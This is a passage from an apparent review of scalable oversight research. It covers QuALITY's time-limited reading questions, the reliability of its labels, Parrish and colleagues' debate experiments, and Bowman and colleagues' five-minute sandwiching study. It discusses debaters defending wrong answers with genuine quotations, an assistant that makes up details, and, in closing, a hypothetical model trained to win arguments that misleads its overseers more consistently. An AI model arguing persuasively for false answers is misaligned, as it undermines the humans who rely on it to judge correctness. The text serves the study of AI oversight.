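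Choosing questions this way makes it easy to overestimate how much any help improves accuracy. Some questions are in the HARD subset because five particular readers were unlucky, and a new group will do better on them without help. In the example with half the questions at 25% and half at 70%, the original readers would have been right on 23% of the HARD questions, and a new group under the same limit would be right on 32%. An experimenter who compared aided judges with the original readers would wrongly attribute those nine points to the debate. Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own baseline, in which judges had 90 seconds with the passage and no arguments.

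It is easy to confuse a question that most hurried readers miss with one they cannot answer. In a talk to safety researchers, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said that people who get a minute or so to search the story still won't get these questions right. But timed readers were right nearly half the time across the whole dataset, and two out of five may have answered even a HARD question correctly.

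Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raise a different objection to using the dataset for safety research. They found a rank correlation of 88.8% between chat models' scores on QuALITY and their scores on general tests. They conclude that QuALITY measures general capability, and that many oversight methods built on such datasets are capability research labelled as safety research. The correlation is good evidence about models that answer the questions themselves, which is the use Pang and colleagues designed the dataset for. It has less bearing on a debate experiment, which scores a human judge and includes the model's ability to read the story as part of the set-up.

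## Where the correct answers come from

The argument for time limits depends on experimenters knowing the right answers independently of the judge. In QuALITY, they rely on answers from people who could spend as long as they liked with the text.

### Reading without a clock

Pang and colleagues gave each untimed reader one text with all 20 of its questions. Readers typically spent 50 to 60 minutes on a text and also rated how clear each question was. Three people answered each question in the training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and score models.

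The writer of the question voted along with the readers, and an answer became the label if it won more than half of the votes. To overrule the writer, all the readers in a group of three, or at least four in a group of five, had to choose the same other answer. The label differs from the writer's answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions, or about 4%.

Pang and colleagues then dropped every question that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. Individual readers' answers matched the final label 91.2% of the time. This overstates their accuracy a little, because each reader's vote helped decide the label.

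### How good the labels are

For a fairer test, Pang and colleagues had three new readers, whose votes did not count towards the labels, answer each of 367 questions about 20 texts. The majority answer of the three matched the label on 97.0% of EASY questions, 89.1% of HARD ones and 93.5% overall.

The HARD figure is the important one for oversight research, and it is less certain than it looks. The percentages fit 147 matches out of 165 HARD questions, and with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%. It is also the accuracy of a vote, whereas a judge in a debate study usually decides alone. If each reader is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of three are right with probability 3p² − 2p³. A result of 89.1% would then mean that a single reader is right only about 80% of the time. In practice readers probably stumble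 over the same questions, so the figure for one careful person is likely to be somewhere between 80% and 89%. (Judges in debate studies have an easier task in one respect, since they choose between two options instead of four.)

If some labels are wrong, even a perfect protocol would score below 100%. When a debate leads the judge to the correct answer but the label is wrong, the experimenter records a failure.

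The ceiling also affects how large an improvement looks. Researchers often report the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between judges' unaided accuracy and the best achievable accuracy a protocol closes. Suppose judges are right 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with help. If the best achievable accuracy is 100%, the help closes 60% of the gap. If it is 89%, the same help closes 77% of the gap.

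Later studies tried to raise the ceiling by choosing questions more strictly. Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every untimed reader had chosen the labelled answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* did the same, and also required that every untimed reader call the question clear and that the question writer's answer match the label. A manual check then left 200 questions for its human judges.

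Unanimity among only three readers is a weak filter. If 80% of careful people would pick the marked answer, three readers will all pick it 51% of the time, and five readers 33% of the time. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the training set, where each question had three readers.

Michael and colleagues also estimated how many doubtful questions got through. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the marked answer was correct. They gave a 3, meaning totally ambiguous, 10% of the time, and a 1 or a 2 another 3% of the time. Counting each 3 as half right, Michael and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%. They note that it may be higher, because a debater who disagreed with the marked answer could still have guessed which answer it was.

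### A gap that an hour can close

QuALITY has an answer key because people who fail its questions with 45 seconds mostly succeed with an hour. Without the key, nobody could score a debate about one of its stories. The problem that motivates the experiment is different, because if no person could follow a system's reasoning, nobody could supply the correct answers even with unlimited time.

The usual reply is that every sandwiching study needs a gap that somebody can close. A clinician can close it in Cotra's medical example, and the specialists who wrote the answers can close it in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even critics of the easier designs depend on an answer key. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that hiding material from a judge is a poor proxy for a difference in capability, and instead test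 weaker models as judges of stronger ones on expert-level questions. But they analyse only cases in which two advisers disagree and at least one is right, and they need the key to find those cases.

Answer keys for expert-level questions can also be less reliable than QuALITY's. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests how well AI models can check a written chain of reasoning, using 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. A review of the data corrected the official answers to 14 of the 79. These questions are not a random sample, so the exam's overall error rate may be quite different. Mistakes like these are hard to find when few people can follow the question, whereas anyone with an hour can check a QuALITY label.

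The reply seems right that untimed labels are a legitimate answer key for scoring, and they are cheap and fairly accurate. But it doesn't settle whether judges who could close the gap in an hour make the same mistakes as judges who would need a medical degree to close it.

### Ambiguity that looks like difficulty

Speed validation selects questions that hurried readers get wrong. Readers are also marked wrong when a question is ambiguous or its label is mistaken, so faulty questions tend to collect in the HARD subset. If 5% of all questions had a doubtful answer and all of those ended up in the HARD subset, they would make up 10% of it.

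The clarity ratings fit this, though the difference is small. Untimed readers called HARD questions answerable and unambiguous in 92.8% of ratings, compared with 95.1% for EASY ones. The ratings probably understate the problem. The new readers in the accuracy check marked 98.5% of the questions as clear, but their majority answer did not match the label on 6.5%. In most of those cases, they apparently saw nothing wrong with the question and preferred a different answer.

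A debate can't help a judge much on a question like this, because both debaters may have a reasonable case and the marked answer wins or loses more or less by luck. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their human debates and found that 13% involved a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong label.

Still, ambiguity can explain only a small part of why HARD questions are hard. Even if every question on which the careful readers' vote differed from the label were ambiguous, readers with enough time could still find the answer to about nine in ten HARD questions.

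### What the writer had in mind

Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They acknowledge that debates about a flawed question then become debates about the writer, including mistakes the writer might have made.

The untimed readers had a similar incentive. Pang and colleagues paid them 50 cents for each question on which their answer and clarity rating both matched the majority. If a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, they had someone else redo the work. This is a sensible precaution against careless reading, but it also pulls the labels towards the writers' views.

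One question in the dataset asks whether a character's greatest fear is being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. If a story showed its hero fearing both losing his mind and being alone, a good reader might not find a clear answer in the text. A good test-taker would consider which of the two a question writer was likely to choose.

When people consult an AI model for their own purposes, no question writer has an answer in mind. Someone who asks whether a lease allows pets wants to know about their own lease and their own dog. Michael and colleagues point out that the debaters would then have to find out what the user means, perhaps by asking, and that this creates an opportunity for manipulation. The problem is milder in the experiments because judges can guess at the writer's intention with or without a debate, so comparing debate judges with an unaided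 baseline cancels some of the effect.

### When the model reads better than the people

Untimed labels are a good reference as long as careful people read better than the model. On the full test set, people led the best system on Pang and colleagues' leaderboard by about 38 points in 2021. That lead had shrunk to about ten points by September 2024, when a system using GPT-4o scored 83.1%. The leaderboard has no later entries.

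Newer results come from research on retrieval, in which software selects passages for a model to read. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) reports 86.4% for GPT-4o on all 2,086 questions in the development set, and 93.0% on the questions about the first 20 texts. The human score of 93.5% also comes from only 20 texts, so a difference of a few points between people and models means little.

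GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in that experiment it read only excerpts. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) uses a model's performance with the full article as the upper bound for its comparisons, whereas Pang and colleagues used human performance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a model judge with access to the story already scored 92.5% on the filtered two-option questions.

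Tests with much longer texts also suggest that QuALITY is now easy for AI models. *CorpusQA* (2026) reports an average of 82% for GPT-5 on document collections of up to 128,000 tokens, about 25 times the length of a QuALITY text. Models of that generation still found some long texts difficult. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which uses online discussion threads, GPT-5 scored 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54%. But the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and very probably match or beat untimed readers on QuALITY.

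A model that reads better than the people who wrote the answer key will appear to make mistakes where the key is wrong. Suppose 93% of the labels are correct, each question has two options, and the model's errors are independent of errors in the labels.

| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy measured against the labels | Share of disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 23% |
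| 93% | 87% | 50% |
| 97% | 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 92% | 88% |

When a model disagrees with a label, the experimenter should trust the label if the model is right 80% of the time, but should usually trust the model if it is right 97% of the time. In the second case, the labels are no longer more reliable than the model, as the top layer of a sandwiching experiment needs to be, and experimenters who use them in a debate study will sometimes count the wrong debater as honest.

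Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models score near the ceiling and too close together to tell apart. Saturation alone doesn't harm a debate experiment, but label errors do, because they limit how well the experimenter can measure the judge.

Researchers can repair some of this by rechecking the questions on which strong models disagree with the label. This is fairly easy for a story, because the model can quote the passage it relies on and a person can read that passage in context. Another option is to compute the answers with a program instead of relying on readers' opinions, as *CorpusQA* does using data extracted from the documents. This works for totals and comparisons but not for a character's motives.

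A third option is to let AI models help write the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used a debate between two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as part of its reference standard, and excluded both from its tests. Using debate this way would be circular in a study of debate, because the method being tested would help decide what counts as correct.

### Public stories and public answers

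Pang and colleagues published the texts, the questions and most of the labels, withholding only those for the test set. Debate researchers need labels, so they generally use the questions whose labels are public. Models may have seen this material in training, a problem known as contamination.

Exposure to the texts alone can raise scores considerably. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 39.5% of QuALITY questions correctly without the texts. After further training on synthetic text generated from them, it answered 56.2% correctly. Some researchers also train models on the questions. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used 3,609 questions for training and kept 1,000 for testing. The total, 4,609, equals the number of questions with public labels. They treat the texts as new to the models,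 whereas Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen the stories, which are in the public domain.

Having seen the story before is no great problem for a model debater, which is supposed to know it, but a model judge that has seen it might pick the right answer from memory, whatever the debaters argued. The judge is supposed to start without that knowledge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* checked for this by giving model judges only the question and two options. They scored 48%, about what guessing would give, but that result covers only the models of the time, and newer judges need a new check.

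Human judges are much less likely to have the problem, since few of them will have read an obscure science fiction story from the 1950s. But if their adviser has memorised the answer key, it could recommend the right answer without working it out from the story. The experiment would then overstate how much the adviser helps on a question that nobody has answered before.

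## Debate experiments with timed judges

Once QuALITY supplied questions with an answer key, researchers could test whether debate helps a judge who has no time to read the story. Parrish and colleagues ran the first two such tests at New York University in 2022. In the single-turn study, each side made one argument and the judge had 90 seconds. In the two-turn study, each side could also attack the other's argument, and the judge had five minutes. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either study.

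People wrote the arguments in both studies, because the language models of the time read long texts poorly.

### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork. A writer read the whole passage and then argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters. Each argument came with one to three snippets, which are quotations of up to 250 characters from the passage. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

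In one story, a space pilot called Si Pond visits a fashionable bar, and the question is what shows his humility. The correct answer is that he doesn't realise the people there would consider him a celebrity. The writer defending it quoted a passage in which Si is confused when a woman notices his space pin. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Its defender quoted a line in which Si would have preferred something more tangible, and argued that he cares little for symbols of prestige. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge has to decide which answers the question.

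Judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then clicked a button to open the passage and start a 90-second timer. They could read, search for words, or click on a snippet to jump to its place in the text. When the time ran out, everything disappeared, and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. They learned immediately whether they were right.

Each judge worked in all three conditions, but never saw the same question twice:

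- passage only
- passage and snippets, with the snippets for both answers
- passage, snippets and arguments.

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions: those where the wrong answer had fooled most timed readers in speed validation, those where most untimed readers had considered it the best distractor, and those where both were true.

| Wrong answer popular with | Passage only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
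|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions are in the top row. Overall accuracy was therefore between 65% and 69% with only the passage, about 73% with snippets, and about 70% or 71% with snippets and arguments.

The snippets raised accuracy in every group, by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it in every group, by about 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpret as no clear effect. The experiment was large enough to detect a useful benefit, such as a gain of five points, even though judgements by the same person or about the same story are not quite independent. The published data cover 1,472 questions with three judges each, or about 4,400 judgements per condition. If the judgements were independent, chance would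 typically shift the difference between two conditions by only about one point.

The judges were also careful. About a tenth of the tasks were catch trials, which tested attention by, for example, pairing the wrong answer with an argument about a different question. Among judges who completed at least five of these in a condition, the median accuracy was 88.9%.

The judges were at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. For the questions in the top two rows of the table, at least three of the five timed readers had chosen the same wrong answer. New judges with twice the time and half the options got 68% to 70% of these questions right without help. Parrish and colleagues think the extra time and the shorter list of options made the task much easier, but they have no good explanation for the lower accuracy in the bottom row.

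Some of the timed judges' accuracy may not come from reading the passage. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that a model judge scored 67% on two-option QuALITY questions when it saw only the question and the answers. People scored about the same with the passage and 90 seconds. The comparison is loose because a model may pick up on different cues than people do, and the two experiments used different sets of questions.

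### Five minutes and a reply

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they were written independently. A judge saw two cases side by side, and neither writer had pointed out what was wrong with the other's. For the two-turn study, the researchers hired new writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument.

In one of these debates, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The debater defending this answer opens by noting that the ship's masters want the passengers undamaged, and calls this typical of bounty hunters. The opposing debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's statement that its masters wish to question and examine the passengers.

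The judges were also better. Parrish and colleagues chose 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, gave them a pilot task, and kept the 16 who did best. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the published analysis includes 13 of them. The researchers also used reading times from the pilot to set the five-minute limit.

Judges made two judgements on each question, with up to five minutes for each. In one group of tasks, they first saw the passage, snippets and arguments, and then also saw the counter-arguments with their snippets. In the comparison tasks, they saw the same snippets at each stage but no arguments. There was no passage-only condition because the single-turn study had already found that snippets help.

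Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with the midpoint for abstaining. The option to abstain matters for oversight because a judge who admits to being unsure does less harm than one who confidently picks the wrong answer. Under the first payment scheme, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if correct and cost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents, so abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive. A stricter scheme then made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 75% sure.

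| Payment scheme and judgement | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme, opening round | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| First scheme, opening round | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| First scheme, after replies | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| First scheme, after replies | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
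| Stricter scheme, opening round | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Stricter scheme, opening round | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Stricter scheme, after replies | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Stricter scheme, after replies | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the first scheme, judges who saw arguments were right slightly less often and confidently wrong more often. Under the stricter scheme, the arguments made almost no difference to the answers judges were willing to give. An analysis of variance that excluded abstentions found no significant effect of the arguments, the replies or the payment scheme on accuracy.

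Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake. The evidence for this is thin because the difference under the first scheme was not significant, and the judges worked under the stricter scheme later, after more practice and a reminder that abstaining was part of the task.

The two-turn study was also less able than the single-turn study to detect a small benefit. Without arguments, judges were right on about 81% of the questions they answered. If careful readers with unlimited time would reach about 90%, a debate that closed a third of the gap would raise accuracy by three points. With 13 judges, the study could easily miss an effect of that size.

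### Did the limits bind?

The 90-second limit in the single-turn study didn't cut most judges short. The median judge submitted an answer after 69 seconds with only the passage, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments.

The limit in the two-turn study was looser still. In its pilot, judges read the arguments or snippets first and could then keep the passage open for up to five minutes. The median was 117 seconds, and three quarters of the judgements took 195 seconds or less. In the main task, the five minutes covered both the arguments and the passage, but Parrish and colleagues set the limit to allow enough time for both, even on longer or harder questions.

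Finishing early doesn't prove that a limit had no effect. Someone who knows they have 90 seconds may search a story for a name instead of reading from the beginning, and finish in 50. Test designers use the term "speededness" for how much a time limit changes performance. In *Methods for Measuring Speededness*, Cintron (2021) counts random guessing, unanswered questions and rushed behaviour in general as signs of it. Testers still use an old rule of thumb based on whether 80% of candidates reach the last question, which would miss someone who rushed and finished.

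A better check is to vary the limit and see whether accuracy changes. Parrish and colleagues did this with a separate group of pilot judges. They began with 60 seconds, and several judges complained that they could not read the arguments in that time. In the second round, half of the questions had a 90-second limit. In the third, half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

The paper describes the effect of longer time limits in two ways. Its main text reports virtually no difference in accuracy between 60 and 120 seconds and, if anything, slightly lower accuracy at 120 than at 90. Its appendix reports that there was a very small increase from 60 to 90 seconds, and that the increase with longer limits was largest when judges had only the passage. Both descriptions could be right if accuracy rose a little at 90 seconds and fell again at 120, or if the passage-only judges improved while others got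 worse. Parrish and colleagues show the results in a chart without exact values, so it is hard to tell which happened.

The pilot's design also makes small differences hard to interpret. Judges became more practised from round to round, and the writers received feedback between rounds, so the arguments may have changed too. Only comparisons within a round are fair. These are 60 against 90 seconds in the second round and 90 against 120 in the third, so 60 and 120 seconds can't be compared directly.

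Still, according to both descriptions, doubling the time made little difference to judges who had arguments. The single-turn study also found no correlation between judges' average time and their accuracy. This second finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because slow judges may include both careful people and people who find the task difficult, and the two groups could cancel each other out. It also doesn't show what a particular judge would have gained from another minute.

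Accuracy is apparently flat between one and two minutes with the text but much higher after most of an hour, since untimed readers answer about nine in ten HARD questions correctly by majority vote. A judge can probably do a quick search in the first minute, and the second minute is too short to do anything very different. At 250 words a minute, it is enough to read another 5% of a 5,000-word story.

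Judges may have stopped early because quick answers paid more per hour. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, point out that people have less time for a decision either because of a constraint or because their time is valuable elsewhere. Suppose a single-turn judge, paid 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, is right 65% of the time after a minute. The judge would earn an average of 41 cents a minute, or $24.60 an hour. If another 30 seconds raised their accuracy to 75%, they would average 45 cents a question but only $18 an hour. Reading a whole story for 20 minutes to answer one question would pay about $1.50 an hour.

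On these terms, a judge who wanted to earn well would hurry even without a time limit. So the handicap in the single-turn study probably came from both the time limit and the pay, and removing the limit alone might have changed little. This is realistic for annotators who get paid by the task, but it means experimenters can't set the gap between judge and debater just by changing the limit.

Experimenters could test whether a time limit constrains judges by randomly assigning different limits within the same round and recording how often judges run out of time. They would also need to pay judges enough for accuracy to make using the extra time worthwhile.

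### Why the arguments didn't help

The simplest explanation is that judges didn't have time to use the arguments. This is quite plausible for the single-turn study, even though judges left some of their time unused. Two arguments and their snippets could run to about 2,200 characters, or nearly 400 words, which would take a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute. The median judge spent 57 seconds on these and the passage together, so many must have skimmed. In the pilot for the two-turn study, which had no time limit for this step, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds to read the opening material and decide.

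But the two-turn judges had five minutes and the arguments still didn't help them, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in their judges and payment. Giving the same judges both time limits would have been more informative.

The arguments may also have been too short. Parrish and colleagues capped them at 500 characters so that judges could read them in time, and the time limit may therefore have weakened the debaters as well as the judge. When the evidence in a story is spread over several scenes, 500 characters may be enough to assert an interpretation but not to defend it. The two-turn study reused the same opening arguments, so neither study tested longer ones. Parrish and colleagues had a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments rated for quality, and the averages were above 7 out of 10. But the raters judged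 whether the writers had done the best they could under the constraints of the task, so the ratings don't show whether 500 characters was enough.

Parrish and colleagues had themselves suggested the lack of rebuttal as an explanation, and they tested it by adding a round of counter-arguments. They judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. Under the first payment scheme, accuracy hardly changed after judges read the counter-arguments. Under the stricter scheme, the share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw only the additional snippets. So one round of rebuttal is not enough, at least on this task.

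A longer exchange might still work. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to avoid lying when they may always have to answer another challenge. In the two-turn study, nobody could reply to a counter-argument, so a writer could make a false claim in one without being caught. Judges couldn't ask questions either, so the honest side had no way of finding out if a judge was confused about a particular point.

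Some judges distrusted the arguments, which is understandable because half the arguments defended a wrong answer. Of 91 judges who answered a survey after the single-turn study, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them. If distrust were the main problem, judges who read the arguments should have done better than those who ignored them, but Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference. Judges who reported reading the snippets, however, were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. The survey can't completely rule out distrust as the main problem, because judges chose whether to read the arguments, and those who ignored them may have been better at searching the text.

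Judges who did use the arguments seem to have given some weight to the wrong features. They were about 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra snippet. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so a preference for length can only have added noise. Several judges in the two-turn study also said they had chosen the more detailed answer.

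Michael and colleagues suggest instead that the judges had too much access to the story. If people can learn more from skimming the passage than from a short argument, they may reasonably pay little attention to the argument. In the dispute about bounty hunters, for example, a judge who can search the story for the word "bounty" doesn't need a debater to tell them that it isn't there. Michael and colleagues give the time limit as 90 seconds for both studies, but the two-turn judges actually had five minutes, which makes this explanation stronger.

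In the comparison condition, judges had not only the passage but also the snippets that the writers had selected to support both answers. In a real debate, choosing the evidence is a large part of what the debaters contribute, and someone supervising an AI model's reading of a long text would not have these quotations until somebody found them. Both studies therefore measured what the arguments add for a judge who already has the evidence.

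In the single-turn study, judges who had snippets and arguments did better in every group of questions than judges who had only the passage. Their accuracy was 71%, compared with 67% for judges with only the passage. If the best achievable accuracy is 90%, the snippets and arguments together closed about a sixth of the gap, while the snippets alone closed about a quarter. The debate format therefore helped the judges somewhat, apparently because it pointed them to the right paragraphs. This fits the evidence that many HARD questions depend on a paragraph or two that hurried readers fail to find.

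The questions themselves were also a problem. Parrish and colleagues reviewed the debates from four passages and found that some questions had one clearly correct answer, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The writer with the wrong answer was at a strong disadvantage on the clear questions, but the two sides were more evenly matched on the interpretive ones, where both answers could be partly right. Arguments can do little to raise accuracy on interpretive questions, however long the judge has.

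The data count fairly strongly against a lack of time or a missing rebuttal as the whole explanation, and less strongly against distrust. They can't separate the effects of short arguments, judges who couldn't ask questions, and a comparison condition that already included the best evidence, because both studies had all three. An experiment could separate them by changing one at a time, starting with whether the judge can see the passage. The two-turn pilot came close to this, because its judges first decided without the passage, some from arguments and snippets and others from snippets alone. However, Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set the time limit.

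Debate has done better in later experiments with human judges, including those in which Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific topics. Michael and colleagues also allowed longer debates and let judges ask questions, so their result doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

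## Sandwiching with a five-minute limit

Time-limited readers gained much more from an AI assistant than they had from written arguments. In late 2022, shortly after the debate studies, Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave people five minutes to answer a QuALITY question with the help of a chatbot that had the whole story. They answered correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% without the chatbot. Nobody had tried Cotra's sandwiching proposal before this. The proposal calls for non-experts, and good readers could fill that role because the time limit made them less accurate than the model.

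### An assistant that had the whole story

Five people answered questions about the stories, and another five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Bowman and colleagues recruited all ten through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that paid at least $20 an hour but no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The QuALITY questions had four options and were a random sample, so not all came from the HARD subset.

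The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. The story appeared as the first message in the chat, and participants could scroll through it. The clock started when the task opened, so the five minutes included reading the question, writing to the assistant and checking its replies. When time ran out, the interface submitted whichever answer the participant had selected. The instructions told participants not to read the story from start to finish, and warned that anyone who just asked the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

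Reading one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes, so with a five-minute limit, the model's advantage over the participants was almost entirely speed. The participants could see everything the model could see, and with half an hour they could probably have answered most of the questions alone. When it answered directly, the model was right only 59.2% of the time, far less often than readers without a time limit.

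Participants had no time limit on the MMLU questions, but they could not search the web. Someone who doesn't know what a negative covenant is in property law won't find out by spending more time on the question. The model had learned a lot of specialist knowledge in training that the participants lacked, so the gap between them and the model was an ability gap.

| | Timed QuALITY | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
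| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model, direct answer | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Reference for experts or untimed readers | 93.5% | 90.0% |

For the best-of-20 result, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered using the version that a reward model rated highest. On MMLU it also saw five sample questions with their answers. The weighted vote combines four people's answers and gives more weight to confident ones. The 90.0% for MMLU is only the test creators' estimate of what a panel of specialists would score.

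The 28-point gain on the stories is too large to be explained by which questions were chosen. The ten-point lead over the model's best result is less certain, because the choice of 100 questions alone could shift the participants' average by two to four points. The model's score also depended heavily on the prompt. Letting it reason first added almost eight points, and better prompting might have added more.

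Voting raised the accuracy of unaided people by nine points on MMLU but by little more than one point on the stories. The MMLU gain is what one would expect if people knew different things. On the stories, the four readers had probably missed the same passages or fallen for the same tempting wrong answers. When readers had the assistant, voting added nine points on the stories too, perhaps because their separate conversations turned up different evidence.

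### Using the model to find the passage

In their notes on what worked, participants said that on the stories they mainly used the assistant to find relevant quotations, which they could check against the text. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive term, such as "Jupiter" or "radium gun", that they could search for. They found the assistant less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints.

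One published conversation is about a story in which a spaceman called Dennis spends a night in a pleasure palace. The question is how this hurt him other than financially. The participant asked for a quotation containing the answer, but the assistant returned the opening of the story, which didn't contain it. The participant then asked about details in the answer options one at a time, such as whether Dennis had a girlfriend and whether he ever went into rehab. When asked whether Dennis was mugged, the assistant replied "yes" and described a space battle. The participant still chose the correct answer, that Dennis missed a call to help catch a pirate, was disciplined by his employer and lost his girlfriend.

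An MMLU participant used a similar method and got the answer wrong. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether the laissez-faire style did, and then whether the authoritarian style did. The assistant answered "false" both times, although the authoritarian style was correct. It had also described the democratically led group as the most productive, so the participant, who had nothing on the screen that could have exposed the mistake, chose the democratic style.

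These are only two conversations, but they illustrate how much the time-limited judge depends on having the text. A hurried reader can verify a claim in seconds once shown the right passage. This fits the debate studies, in which quotations made judges more accurate but arguments didn't.

### The participant who didn't need help

The published averages leave out one of the five people in each group. On QuALITY, without the assistant and with the same five-minute limit, the person left out scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%.

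Reading a 5,000-word story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words a minute. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but their other contact with this participant suggested that the person was an exceptional speed-reader. The participant's score of 89% is close to what individual readers achieve without a time limit, so the limit apparently barely lowered it.

With all five people included, the unaided average is (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7%, which reduces the model's lead with direct answers from 10.6 points to 2.5. That average would describe nobody in the group, since the five-minute limit left four people far behind the model and one still far ahead of it.

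Bowman and colleagues explain that sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can provide. Both people they excluded had outscored the model's best result, so neither met this condition. The one in the MMLU group seemed unusually good at trivia and scored 84% alone. Excluding the people who need help least makes it harder to notice when help is useless. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions create a selection effect, which they call real but unavoidable.

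The main finding would probably still hold. If the fast reader had also scored 89% with the assistant, the average would have risen from 56.7% to 79.2%, a gain of about 23 points instead of 28.

The selection effect may have been avoidable. The unaided questions came last, so the researchers could not use those scores to screen people beforehand. A short test at the start would have let them set the exclusion rule in advance. They could also have kept the fast reader and allowed that person only a minute or two per story. Being able to make this adjustment is an advantage of time limits, since researchers have no comparable way to make someone temporarily worse at trivia.

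A comparison with speed validation also shows that judging the size of the gap requires knowing each participant's unaided accuracy as well as the time limit. Pang and colleagues' readers did about as well in 45 seconds as the four participants here did in five minutes, perhaps because the readers had passed a qualification test and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

### Advantages that a real overseer would not have

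The interface revealed the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to see which strategies were working and try new ones, but they recognise that revealing the answers removes one of the main difficulties of oversight. Someone supervising a model on questions with no known answer has to decide without feedback whether a method is reliable.

The feedback led to little measurable improvement. Accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But people may have learned within the first ten or twenty questions how far to trust the assistant, and comparing the two halves would largely miss that.

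Everyone used the assistant first and worked alone afterwards, so any benefit from practice would have gone to the unaided condition. Bowman and colleagues conclude that learning could only have made the assistant look less useful. Boredom could have made it look more useful, because people had to answer 100 more questions alone after 100 with the assistant, with no extra reward for correct answers. Having half the group start alone would have dealt with both problems.

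The assistant's training also had not rewarded it for misleading people or defending wrong answers, although it made many mistakes. Participants could sometimes expose a mistake by clearing the conversation and asking again, because the assistant would then contradict itself. A model that had learned to win arguments might be more consistent. Checking its quotations would also be less effective, since the writers in the debate studies found genuine quotations to support wrong answers.

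### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

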